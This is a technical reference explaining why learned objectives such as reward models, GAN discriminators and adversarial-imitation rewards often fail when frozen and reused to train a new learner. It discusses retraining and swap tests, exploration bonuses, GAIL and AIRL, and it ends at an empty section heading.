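# When a learned objective only works for the learner it was trained with

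## What a learned objective is and how to test it without its first learner

A learned objective is a score or loss that a trained model or an evolved process produces, and that developers use to train or assess another model. Much of machine learning uses objectives that someone can write down, such as the share of misread digits or the points in a game. But no formula measures whether a picture passes for a photograph or whether a summary is good, so developers train one model to produce a score and another to do well on it. The score often works for the model that trained against it from the beginning, but fails when developers apply it to a different model. This matters because developers often replace their models, and the human judgements behind many learned objectives are expensive to collect.

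### The basic vocabulary

The learner is the model in training, together with its starting point, architecture and training algorithm. Reinforcement learning trains the learner by trial and error on a numerical score, and the learner's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A reward is a single number for how desirable an action, situation or whole response is. Training makes actions more likely when they score above some baseline and less likely when they score below it.

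A reward model is a network that supplies the reward where no formula exists. People usually compare two responses, or two clips of behaviour, and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the network's scores r until they fit those choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher one, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. The formula uses only the gap, so the data don't determine the absolute level of the scores. The data also provide little information about behaviour unlike anything people compared.

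A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell the learner's outputs from real examples, or from the outputs of an expert or a teacher model. The learner scores well when the classifier misidentifies the source of its outputs. The image generators known as GANs are the classic case.

A critic predicts how much reward a given policy will collect from a given point on, and it trains on the rewards that policy collected. Lambert also calls it a value function and writes it V^π, with the policy π as a superscript, because the correct prediction depends on the policy. For example, a chess position with a difficult forced mate has a high value for a policy that finds the mate and a much lower value for one that does not.

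A judge is a language model that compares or grades the responses of other models. Often it is given only a prompt with instructions, though some developers train models for the job. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to turn a judge's verdicts into a reward. Each question comes with a list of weighted criteria, the judge marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last criteria gets 0.7.

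### Three ways to use a learned objective

Developers can update the objective together with its learner. In preference-based reinforcement learning, for example, the policy acts, people compare clips of what it did, developers refit the reward model, the policy trains on the new version, and the cycle repeats. Developers normally update discriminators and critics alongside their learners too.

They can also freeze the objective, so its parameters stop changing, and train the same learner against it. Lambert's book describes the basic recipe for language models, which is to train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the frozen reward model.

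Researchers can also freeze the learned objective and use it to train a new learner that had no part in making it. This can be useful when the dynamics of the environment change, because training a new policy on the learned reward can be more efficient than transferring the old policy, according to *DrS* (2024), a paper on reusable rewards for robot manipulation. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) also mentions retraining to use a better training algorithm or a different architecture.

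### Why a well-behaved first learner proves little

Most papers on reward learning report how well the first learner did. McKinney and colleagues object that the first learner's good behaviour does not show that the reward function is sound, and the way joint training works supports this. The first learner was trained on every version of the objective, and early versions corrected its early mistakes. By the end it no longer makes those mistakes, so the final version can score them wrongly without any visible effect. A new learner starts out making those same mistakes and has only the final version to correct them.

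None of this matters to someone who only wants a policy for the original environment, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward. But McKinney and colleagues argue that in that case the method has learned a policy and should not count as having learned a reward function.

### The retraining test

The direct test is to freeze the objective, train a new learner on it from scratch, and score that learner by the true objective, which it never received during training. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early version as a small part of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). McKinney and colleagues focused on this test and found reward functions that failed it. For each setting in their simulated-robot experiments, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new learners on each learned reward function, so a poor average across the fifty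 learners is much less likely to be due to one unlucky random seed.

A new learner's low score needs a comparison. Comparing it with the first learner's score shows whether performance dropped when the objective was reused. A learner trained directly on the true objective is also a useful control, because if it does badly too, the task or the algorithm is at fault.

The test becomes more demanding as the new learner differs more from the old one. A new random seed is the mildest change, and a new algorithm, architecture or environment is a larger one. Training length also matters. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used simulated preferences to learn corrections to flawed hand-written rewards, then trained new policies on the corrected rewards. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic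 control, blood-glucose management and pandemic policy. When training continued well past the number of steps used during reward learning, the pandemic policy improved further but the glucose policy deteriorated. These averages rest on three seeds, but they are enough to show that a reward that passes at one training length may fail at another.

The test also needs a true objective, which is why much of the evidence comes from simulators, where the experimenter knows the real reward and can generate preferences from it. Open-ended text has no known reward, so Zhang and colleagues train language models with a smaller judge and then score them with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader not used in training. This is a reasonable substitute, but one of their training judges is GPT-OSS-20B, which is from the same model family and may make the same errors.

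### The swap test

Another check needs no new training. The experimenter takes several finished runs, pairs the objective from one run with the learner from another, and compares these mixed pairs with the original ones. *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks* (Im, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) used this check to rank the generators of two GANs, pairing each generator with both discriminators. The winner was the generator whose images more often fooled the other GAN's discriminator, provided that both discriminators did about equally well on held-out real images.

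The same table can measure how much two partners depend on having trained together. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses it for pairs of game-playing policies, with partners from the same run on the diagonal and partners from separate runs everywhere else. In one small game, the average return was 30.44 on the diagonal and 20.03 off it, a loss of 34.2%, although every run used identical training conditions. Two other games showed no such loss, presumably because they did not require the players to coordinate. The same calculation works when each pair consists of an objective and a learner. An experimenter can also pair an objective and a learner from different stages of a single run, such as a late discriminator with an early generator.

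Swapping tests whether an objective can score another learner's outputs, but not whether it can train that learner. A score that sorts finished work correctly may give a learner at the start of training no information about how to improve.

### Which failures belong to the subject

Some objectives are bad for every learner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of rewarding average vehicle speed as a proxy for traffic flow. Cars can raise the score by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast. Any sufficiently capable learner, including the first, could learn to do this, so changing the learner does not fix the reward.

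This report is about learned objectives that work with their first learner but fail with another. Showing that an objective is one of these requires both results, because without the first learner's score, a failed retraining test could equally mean that the objective never worked at all.

### Three reasons for the failure

The literature has no common names for these reasons, so the three labels that follow are this reference's own.

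An objective is relative by definition when its correct value depends on a particular learner, even with unlimited data. The critic is one example. Another comes from goals that concern a learner's whole pattern of behaviour, such as dividing time evenly between two rooms. Suppose each room gives a fixed reward. If one room gives more, the best policy stays there. If both give the same, every policy is equally good, including one that never leaves the first room, so no fixed reward singles out the even split. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove that some goals, such as maximally even exploration, have no fixed reward whose best policies are exactly the policies that meet the goal. Their solution keeps changing the reward in response to what the learner has done so far. They place adversarial imitation in the same broad family of problems,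 but ordinary reinforcement learning belongs to that family too, so membership alone does not make an objective relative.

An objective is limited by coverage when it is accurate only on the kind of behaviour its training data contained. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network learned to reproduce the true reward of an environment called CoinFlipGoal from an expert's play. It matched the true reward closely on familiar transitions, but it seemed to use only the pixels of the frame after each move, which are not enough to compute the real rule. In a changed environment, it would have led a policy towards an object that destroys the goal, resulting in a true return of zero. More varied data could help here, but it would not help with an objective that is relative by definition.

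An objective is limited by optimisation when it ranks outputs correctly but gives a particular learner little usable training signal. Several language-model training algorithms sample a group of responses to one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all eight responses in a group score 0.8, none is above average and the learner gets no training signal from them, even if the scores are accurate. A different learner, with more varied responses, could learn from the same objective. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) ties this to reward variance, which is how much the scores differ across the outputs a given policy is likely to produce. In its experiments, training on a fixed budget could produce a worse policy with a more accurate reward model than with a less accurate one that had higher reward variance, and different language models did best with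 different reward models.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings agreed with reference labels less often than the verdicts did in all four settings, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Many of the margins are small, though the direction of the result is consistent with the ratings producing fewer tied scores.

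A retraining test can fail for more than one reason at once, and the failure alone does not show which. Comparing the frozen scores with the true objective on the new learner's own outputs helps narrow down the cause. If the scores rank those outputs correctly and the learner still does not improve, the cause is probably optimisation. If they rank the outputs incorrectly, the remaining question is whether better data could have corrected the ranking.

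### An exploration bonus in numbers

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar places. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes it as a term added to the environment's own reward. A standard version is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a place. These visit counts are about the simplest thing an objective can learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) writes the bonus as 1/√(N+1), with N counting only earlier visits, which avoids dividing by zero for a place the learner has never entered.

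Suppose a learner can visit five rooms, and its only reward is a bonus of 1/√n for a room it has visited n times. After 25 visits to one room and 4 to another, the bonuses are 0.2 and 0.5, so the less familiar room is the better destination. As the learner keeps visiting that room, the room's advantage shrinks, and the learner has reason to move on. Eventually it has visited each room 100 times, so it has explored by any reasonable standard, and every bonus is 1/√100 = 0.1.

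We now freeze those five numbers and give them to a new learner. The table compares what the new learner earns from 500 visits under the frozen bonus with what it would earn if it kept its own counts, starting from zero.

| How the new learner spends 500 visits | Own counts | Frozen at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in each room | about 93 | 50 |
| All 500 in one room | about 43 | 50 |

With its own counts, the learner earns more by spreading out its visits. Under the frozen bonus it earns 50 whatever it does, so the bonus that led the first learner to explore the building no longer favours any room. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) note in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* that any policy is likewise optimal once the bonuses have shrunk to zero. They reset the counts at random moments during training to keep the agent exploring.

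Freezing the bonuses earlier does not help. Suppose four rooms have had 100 visits each and the fifth has had one. The frozen bonus is then 0.1 in each of the first four rooms and 1 in the fifth. The new learner does best to enter the fifth room and stay there, because a frozen bonus never falls. More data would not help either, since 0.1 was the correct value for the first learner. The formula does transfer, as long as it uses each learner's own counts. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, call such bonuses "non-stationary by definition" and give the learner the counts as an extra input. This makes the bonus a fixed function of what the learner observes, and it improved exploration in their experiments.

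Even the first learner can use up the reward. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of reward as "nearly always a consumable resource". In the paper's hypothetical example, a learner explores half of one maze, then happens to enter a second and explores all of it. The path back to the unexplored half of the first maze now gives almost no reward, because the learner has already collected the bonuses along it.

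A bonus with live counts can also mislead every learner. Viteri and colleagues construct a machine with two modes: one reveals at the start whether an alarm will ever ring, and the other runs a display of random digits and colours. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises their count bonus chooses the display. A new learner with its own counts would do the same, so this fault is the same kind as the traffic reward's, not the frozen bonus's.

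## GAN discriminators and their generators

A frozen exploration bonus fails because its correct values depend on where the learner has already been. A GAN discriminator's correct scores also depend on its learner, the generator, and a short formula gives the exact dependence. Trained discriminators don't follow the formula exactly, though, and some have worked on generators from other training runs.

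### The game and its best discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up a game between two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

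Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the discriminator to raise V on a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. The second generates a new batch and adjusts the generator to lower V. The generator never receives a real image and learns only from the gradient that passes through the discriminator. This gradient indicates how a small change to a generated image would change its score.

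To find the best discriminator for one fixed generator, let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. Each image x then contributes this much to V:

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x))

If D can be any function at all, its value at one image places no limit on its value at another, so we can maximise each contribution separately. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), which equals zero when

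D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

The formula for the discriminator's correct score on an image includes the generator's probability for that image, so the correct score depends on which generator the discriminator is paired with.

### The same image against two generators

Suppose that every photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and that real photographs are split evenly between the two. Generator A produces too many cats and generator B too few.

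| Generator | Share of cats | D* for a cat | D* for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 |
| B | 20% | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.38 |
| Matches the data | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A discriminator trained against generator A gives a cat image a score of 0.36, and one trained against generator B gives it 0.71. Both scores are correct because they estimate the probability that the image is real, and most cat images are generated in A's training but real in B's.

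If we freeze A's discriminator and train a new generator on it, the new generator does best by producing only dogs, because dogs always score higher than cats. Training therefore worsens even a generator that starts with the correct even split. In the original game, the discriminator's next updates would have lowered the score of dogs as soon as they became too common. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the discriminator must stay "synchronized well with G", because a generator that trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator can collapse many different inputs into the same image.

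A discriminator taken from the end of a successful run does not help a new generator either. Once the old generator matches the data, p_gen equals p_data and D* is 1/2 for every image that either of them produces. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this match is the generator's only optimum, with V = −log 4. A constant score has no slope, so it gives a new generator no direction to improve. For images that neither the data nor the old generator produces, the formula gives 0/0, and the proof leaves D undefined. Much of a new generator's early output, such as blurs and static, is likely to fall in this group.

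The procedure for training a discriminator transfers to other generators, even though a frozen discriminator does not. If we refit the discriminator to its optimum for each generator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions, which is zero only when the two match. This applies the same standard to every generator, as the exploration bonus did when each learner kept its own counts, but each generator needs its own discriminator.

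One part of D* is the same for all generators. If a generator sometimes outputs static, which never occurs among the real photographs, then p_data is 0 for those images and D* is 0, however often the generator produces them. So a discriminator can contain information about both which images are unrealistic and which realistic images the generator produces too often. Only the correct scores for realistic images depend on the generator. The information about unrealistic images could be useful for other generators, provided that the discriminator trained on similar flaws and has kept what it learned.

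### When the discriminator is too good

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) studied the opposite extreme, a discriminator that is almost never wrong, in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generator with 100 random inputs can reach only a thin slice of the space of possible images, since even a small colour image has thousands of numbers. Real photographs seem to occupy a thin slice too. Two such slices rarely coincide over a large area, just as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at points.

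Arjovsky and Bottou prove that in this situation a perfect discriminator exists. It outputs 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, and it is flat around almost every image of either kind. No small change to a generated image then improves its score. They also bound the gradient for discriminators that are merely close to perfect. If the discriminator's outputs and slopes are within ε of the perfect ones, the generator's gradient is smaller than

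M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its parameters. The bound is 0.11M for ε = 0.1 and about 0.001M for ε = 0.001, so improving the discriminator weakens the training signal.

To test this, they trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, and in the best case the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 updates. Accuracy rose quickly even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked very good.

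A discriminator from late in training is likely to give a new generator too little gradient to learn from, because it easily rejects the generator's first images. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same problem early in ordinary training, and recommended that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). This has the same equilibrium and a much stronger early gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou found that, with this change, the gradients became larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images noticeably worse. They proposed adding noise to both real and generated images so that the two distributions overlap.

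### What discriminators forget

A discriminator would be more useful to a new generator if it could still recognise the mistakes its own generator made early on. Ordinary training does little to preserve this ability. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that each update uses samples from the current generator only, and that earlier generators are no longer available to sample from.

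Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, measured how much a discriminator loses its ability to recognise earlier fakes. They trained a DCGAN on handwritten digits and saved a set of 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They then trained a fresh discriminator on these sets in order, without going back to earlier ones. After it trained on each new set, its ability to recognise fakes from the previous set dropped steeply. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier sets, reduced the drop but did not remove it.

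Adding this penalty to normal GAN training also improved a DCGAN's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 41.44 to 34.84 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. FID compares the statistics of features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. Part of the benefit may come from preventing the generator from returning to old mistakes that the discriminator can no longer detect.

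The digit experiment is harsher than ordinary training because it trained the discriminator to convergence on each set before starting the next. It shows that a discriminator can forget, but not how much discriminators typically forget.

### Using old and foreign discriminators as scores

Discriminators saved from normal training runs retain a good deal of what they learned. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran the swap test on a large scale in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. They saved 20 checkpoints of the generator and discriminator from one DCGAN run on photographs of house numbers, and paired every generator with every discriminator. In each match, the discriminator classified a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and the generator won a point for every error. Including real images prevents a discriminator from doing well by calling everything fake.

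The researchers summarised the matches by each generator's average win rate and by a skill rating like those used for chess players. Both tracked training progress about as well as a standard score that relies on a pretrained classifier. Some of the most informative matches were between early generators and later discriminators. When they left out all matches between distant checkpoints, the win rate stopped being informative, but the skill rating still worked.

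A second tournament compared six models trained on the same photographs. Five were GANs with various loss functions and architectures, each with 20 generator checkpoints. The sixth was an autoregressive model, which generated images piece by piece and had never trained against a discriminator. Only three of the GANs supplied discriminators, because the other two needed a class label for every image. The resulting ratings broadly agreed with Fréchet distance and put the autoregressive model in the same place. So discriminators could rank images from generators they had never trained with, including one that was not part of a GAN.

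The format of the test made this easier. Each match scores images one at a time, so a generator that produced the same convincing house number over and over could do well. The tournament therefore mostly measures realism, and the correct realism score for an image does not depend on which generator made it. It does little to measure whether a generator produces different kinds of images in the right proportions. The tournament also combines 20 to 60 discriminators, so it doesn't show how reliable a single discriminator would be on a generator it wasn't trained with.

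Even as scores of realism, the discriminators had clear gaps. They rated real photographs only slightly above the best generated ones. Olsson and colleagues also had them score real photographs after distorting them:

- Blur had little effect, possibly because many of the original photographs are blurry.
- Noise lowered the rating sharply, but heavy noise lowered it less than moderate noise did. Noise is a common flaw in early GAN images, so the discriminators had probably learned to detect it.
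- A few small black rectangles lowered the rating more than rectangles covering most or all of the image.

The last result is what one would expect from an objective limited by coverage. As Olsson and colleagues point out, training doesn't require a discriminator to label an unfamiliar image as fake. The discriminator learns to tell which of two known groups an image resembles more, and an almost black rectangle resembles neither.

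The researchers also produced the equilibrium failure in a small experiment. A generator learned to imitate a Gaussian distribution almost perfectly by iteration 8,000, and discriminators saved after that point no longer gave useful scores, even for earlier, worse generators. The researchers replaced these with discriminators from a GAN that trains each network against ten past versions of its opponent. The new discriminators could still score the earlier generators after their own generator had become nearly perfect. So a discriminator can remain useful at equilibrium if its training data still include bad samples.

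### Filtering the output of its own generator

Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, use the score to discard some of a finished generator's images. Rearranging the formula for D* gives the ratio of real to generated probability:

p_data(x) / p_gen(x) = D*(x) / (1 − D*(x))

The method keeps each image with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio. For generator A, the ratio is 0.56 for cats and 5 for dogs, so it keeps every dog and one cat in nine. Out of 90 cats and 10 dogs, about 10 of each remain, matching the even split of the real data.

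If we apply A's discriminator to generator B instead, it keeps about 2 of B's 20 cats and all 80 dogs. The share of cats falls from 20% to under 3%, so the correction that repairs A makes B much worse.

The practical version has to estimate these quantities. Azadi and colleagues continue training the discriminator after the generator's training has stopped, which brings it closer to D* for that generator. They estimate the largest ratio from 10,000 samples. They also shift the acceptance probabilities upwards, because without the shift 98.9% of 20,000 generated images had less than a one in 10,000 chance of acceptance.

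They tested the method on a grid of 25 small clusters of points, counting a sample as good if it was close enough to a cluster. Filtering raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90%, and the samples still covered almost all the clusters. The improvement was smaller without the extra discriminator training. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, filtering improved their best model's FID from 14.79 to 13.57. Its Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images, rose from 62.36 to 76.08. For this model, they added a new final layer to the discriminator and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.

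These good results come from refitting a discriminator to the generator it was trained with. They do not show that the same scores would correct another generator's proportions, and the cat and dog example suggests they would not.

### Using the gradient to improve images

Filtering can only choose among images that the generator has already made. Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, uses the discriminator's gradient to change them, as GAN training does, but leaves the generator's parameters alone. Starting from the random input z₀ of an image, the method searches for a nearby input z that minimises

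distance between z and z₀ − D(G(z)) / k

where D is the discriminator's raw score, before any conversion to a probability, and k is an estimate of how steeply that score can change with the input. The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second raises its score. Twenty small steps were enough to improve the five simpler models that Tanaka trained on CIFAR-10, and ten steps improved two larger ones. The best of the seven went from an FID of 20.74 to 15.78. On ImageNet the gains were slight, for instance from 43.34 to 42.35 in one trial.

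Tanaka also ran a swap test, which is the most direct evidence here that a discriminator's gradient can help a generator it did not train with. One fixed generator had an FID of 25.78 on CIFAR-10, which its own discriminator improved to 21.21. (The caption appears to name the wrong model, but the scores show which generator was used, and therefore which discriminator trained with it.) Discriminators from four other training runs, which differed in loss function or network design, improved the FID to 21.07, 21.45, 23.03 and 24.47. The best of these did marginally better than the generator's own discriminator, while the worst gave less than a third of its improvement.

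This seems to contradict the formula, but the conditions were favourable. All the discriminators had trained on the same photographs with similar networks, so their generators probably had similar flaws. The method also stays close to the starting image and stops after a few steps. When Tanaka removed the distance term in a two-dimensional test and only raised the score, samples from the discriminator's own generator bunched too tightly on one dataset and missed parts of the real distribution on another. Changing the pixels directly, instead of the generator's input, produced what looked like meaningless noise. The frozen discriminator seems to guide small corrections reasonably well but larger changes poorly.

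### Keeping a discriminator usable after training

Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts*, designed discriminators for reuse from the start. Their learner is a segmentor, a network that outlines organs on medical scans. The discriminator receives only these outlines, called masks, and learns to distinguish an expert's masks from the segmentor's. When a new scan arrives, the method freezes the discriminator and trains three small layers in front of the segmentor until the discriminator scores the mask as more realistic. Because this changes the learner's parameters, it is closer to real training than Tanaka's method.

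Valvano and colleagues describe three possible end states for a discriminator whose segmentor has become good. It may give realistic masks the equilibrium score but still recognise unrealistic ones, which is the state they want. It may give everything the equilibrium score because it has forgotten what bad masks look like. Or it may have memorised the real training masks and call everything else fake. They use several measures to avoid the last two:

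- Fake anchors are real masks that they damage by swapping square patches and adding noise. The discriminator trains on these as fakes until the end, so its data always contain some bad masks.
- Smoothness constraints limit how sharply its output can change between similar masks and reduce sudden changes late in training.
- Augmentation shifts, rotates and adds noise to the masks, which makes memorisation harder.

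They measured the results with the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and expert masks overlap perfectly.

| Test data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Heart scans from a stronger type of scanner | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Heart scans from a new scanner manufacturer | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Heart scans, few labelled training examples | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| Abdominal scans, few labelled training examples | 74.0 | 74.3 |
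| Heart muscle scans, few labelled training examples | 62.6 | 65.9 |

The average improved every time, but only one gain exceeds 1.5 points. Removing the fake anchors lowered the score on the third dataset from 74.2 to 72.8, but both scores were measured before the tuning stage. The comparison shows that the anchors helped train a better segmentor, but it doesn't measure how much they help when the discriminator is reused.

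The discriminator never receives the scan, so it cannot tell when a realistic mask is in the wrong place, and in a few cases tuning made such a mask worse. With an earlier version of the method, Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021) found that tuning for more than about 100 steps also reduced performance, and they stopped at 50 (*Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training*). The later version allows up to 1,000 steps but keeps the mask with the best discriminator score.

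None of these experiments tests whether a frozen discriminator can train a new generator from scratch. Tanaka's foreign discriminators adjust the inputs of a finished generator, and Valvano and colleagues tune a few layers of the segmentor that the discriminator trained with. The evidence supports using a frozen discriminator for small corrections, but not as the sole objective for a new generator. There are good theoretical reasons to expect such training to fail, since the score may be flat, undefined for early outputs, or highest for a narrow set of images.

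### Keeping the features and discarding the score

A discriminator can also serve as a feature extractor. Developers remove its final real-or-fake output and train a new classifier on the features that its earlier layers extract from an image. Valvano and colleagues cite several earlier papers that did this. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018) gave the discriminator an additional training task that needs no human labels, so that it would keep useful features as the generator changed. This discriminator's features were better than those of ordinary GAN discriminators.

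A discriminator's features are easier to reuse than its real-or-fake output, because a shape or texture that helps identify an object is useful whichever generator the discriminator was trained against. But a new classifier trained on those features learns from its own labels, so it reuses the trained network and not the learned objective.

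## Rewards learned from demonstrations by adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation trains a policy the way a GAN trains a generator. Recordings of an expert replace the real photographs, and the discriminator's score becomes the policy's reward. The final discriminator is usually as hard to reuse as a GAN's. But some later methods learn a separate reward alongside the discriminator, and a few of these rewards have been used to train new policies from scratch.

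### GAIL and its moving reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a learner that has recordings of an expert but no reward and no way to ask the expert for more. The recordings are pairs of a state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the action a that the expert took there. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces its own state–action pairs.
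2. The discriminator D takes a training step towards telling these pairs from the expert's. Here D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner, the reverse of the usual GAN convention.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement-learning step to lower its total cost, where each pair costs log D(s, a).

On the harder simulated-robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. But Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a "local cost function", because it only indicates how to improve the current policy. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the discriminator gives every state-action pair from either of them a score of 1/2, as in a GAN at equilibrium, so the final discriminator can't train a new learner.

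In theory, the full GAIL objective can be an exception because it includes a bonus, weighted by λ, for randomness (entropy) in the policy. The paper's duality proof implies that if λ is positive and training reaches an exact equilibrium, the final cost has a single best policy, so a new learner with the same bonus would arrive at the first learner's policy. This works because the bonus keeps the first learner slightly more random than the expert, so the discriminator never becomes completely flat.

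Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the expert goes left 90% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the learner ends up going left about 86% of the time, and the learned cost of going left is 0.18 lower than that of going right. With λ = 0.001 the difference falls to about 0.002, and with λ = 0 it disappears. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 for every task except one, where 0.001 helped slightly, so their final discriminators would provide little or no training signal.

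In practice, a discriminator can be worse than one that gives all behaviour the same reward. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) ran GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward and used every saved discriminator to score its behaviour from each stage of training. Early discriminators were better at identifying bad running, and late ones were better at identifying good running. The converged discriminator gave bad running a higher reward than good running, presumably because later training had overwritten what it learned from early attempts.

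Luo and colleagues also ran the retraining test on four simulated robots without changing the environment. GAIL's first learners came within 3% of the expert's return or exceeded it on all four. New policies trained on the frozen final discriminator did not reach expert level on any robot. GAIL therefore meets both conditions for a learner-dependent failure.

### AIRL takes the learner out of the score

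Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep GAIL's training loop but give the discriminator a fixed form. Their method is called AIRL, and its D is the probability that the pair came from the expert:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

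The term π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The program already knows this number, so training the discriminator only adjusts f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to

f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The second term is an entropy bonus, so the policy is really training on f and being paid to stay random.

When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D can only be 1/2 if exp(f) equals π(a|s), which is now the expert's probability of taking that action, so f can still be used to train a new learner. In the example above, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right. A new policy that starts at 50% left would receive a reward of 0.59 for left and −1.61 for right, so it would move towards left. At 90% left, both rewards are zero and the policy stops changing.

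The separation is complete only at the end of training. Combining AIRL's form with the optimal-discriminator formula gives, for any learner,

exp(f(s, a)) = expert's probability of a in s × (how often the expert visits s / how often the learner visits s)

The last factor depends on the learner until the learner and the demonstrator visit each state equally often. Training does not determine f in states that neither of them visits, and a new learner may start in those states. GAIL's score is defined relative to the learner it was trained with, whereas AIRL's f, at the optimum, is at worst limited by which states were visited during training.

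### Why f still depends on the environment

Fu and colleagues show that, at the optimum, f equals the expert's advantage function. An action's advantage measures how good the action is compared with the value of the state the expert takes it in, so it depends on where the action leads. Suppose a maze forks, and the left path reaches the goal while a wall blocks the right one. Turning left then has the higher advantage. If someone moves the wall to the left path, f still rewards turning left.

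This is one case of a more general ambiguity. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the following change to a reward r leaves the best policy the same, whatever function Φ is:

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The learner gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so these amounts cancel along any path. Demonstrations from an optimal expert therefore fit r and all of these altered versions, called shaped rewards, equally well.

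A reward that depends only on the state s and action a can include this shaping by learning which state each action leads to. If the environment changes so that an action leads to a different state, the shaping amounts no longer cancel, and the best policy can change.

AIRL's second version splits f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Because g depends only on the current state, it cannot assign reward to an action based on where that action led during training. The shaping can be absorbed by h, which researchers discard after training before they train a new policy on g. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant.

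The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the state. A penalty for using energy, for example, would usually depend on the action.
- The expert is optimal for that reward plus an entropy bonus, and training reaches its optimum.
- The environment is "decomposable". Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.

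Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under every possible set of dynamics.

### The transfer experiments

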